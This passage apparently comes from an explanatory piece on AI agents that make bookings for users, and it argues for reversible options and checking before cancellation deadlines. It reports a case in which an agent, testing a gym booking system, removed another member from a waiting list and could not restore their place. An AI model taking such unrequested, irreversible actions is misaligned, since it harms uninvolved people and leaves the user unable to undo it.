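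In a third case, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it said it couldn't restore the person's place. A backup of the user's data wouldn't have helped, because the lost place belonged to someone else.

Reversible options can cost more, as refundable hotel rooms often do. For the dinner, free cancellation is worth insisting on because the agent may have misread something and the user may not notice until later.

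These protections also expire. Trash folders may empty automatically after a while, a hold on a card turns into a charge, and queued messages go out. The user therefore has to check before the earliest deadline. If the restaurant allows free cancellation until January 21, a user who first reads the confirmation on January 22 will find any mistake too late to cancel for free.
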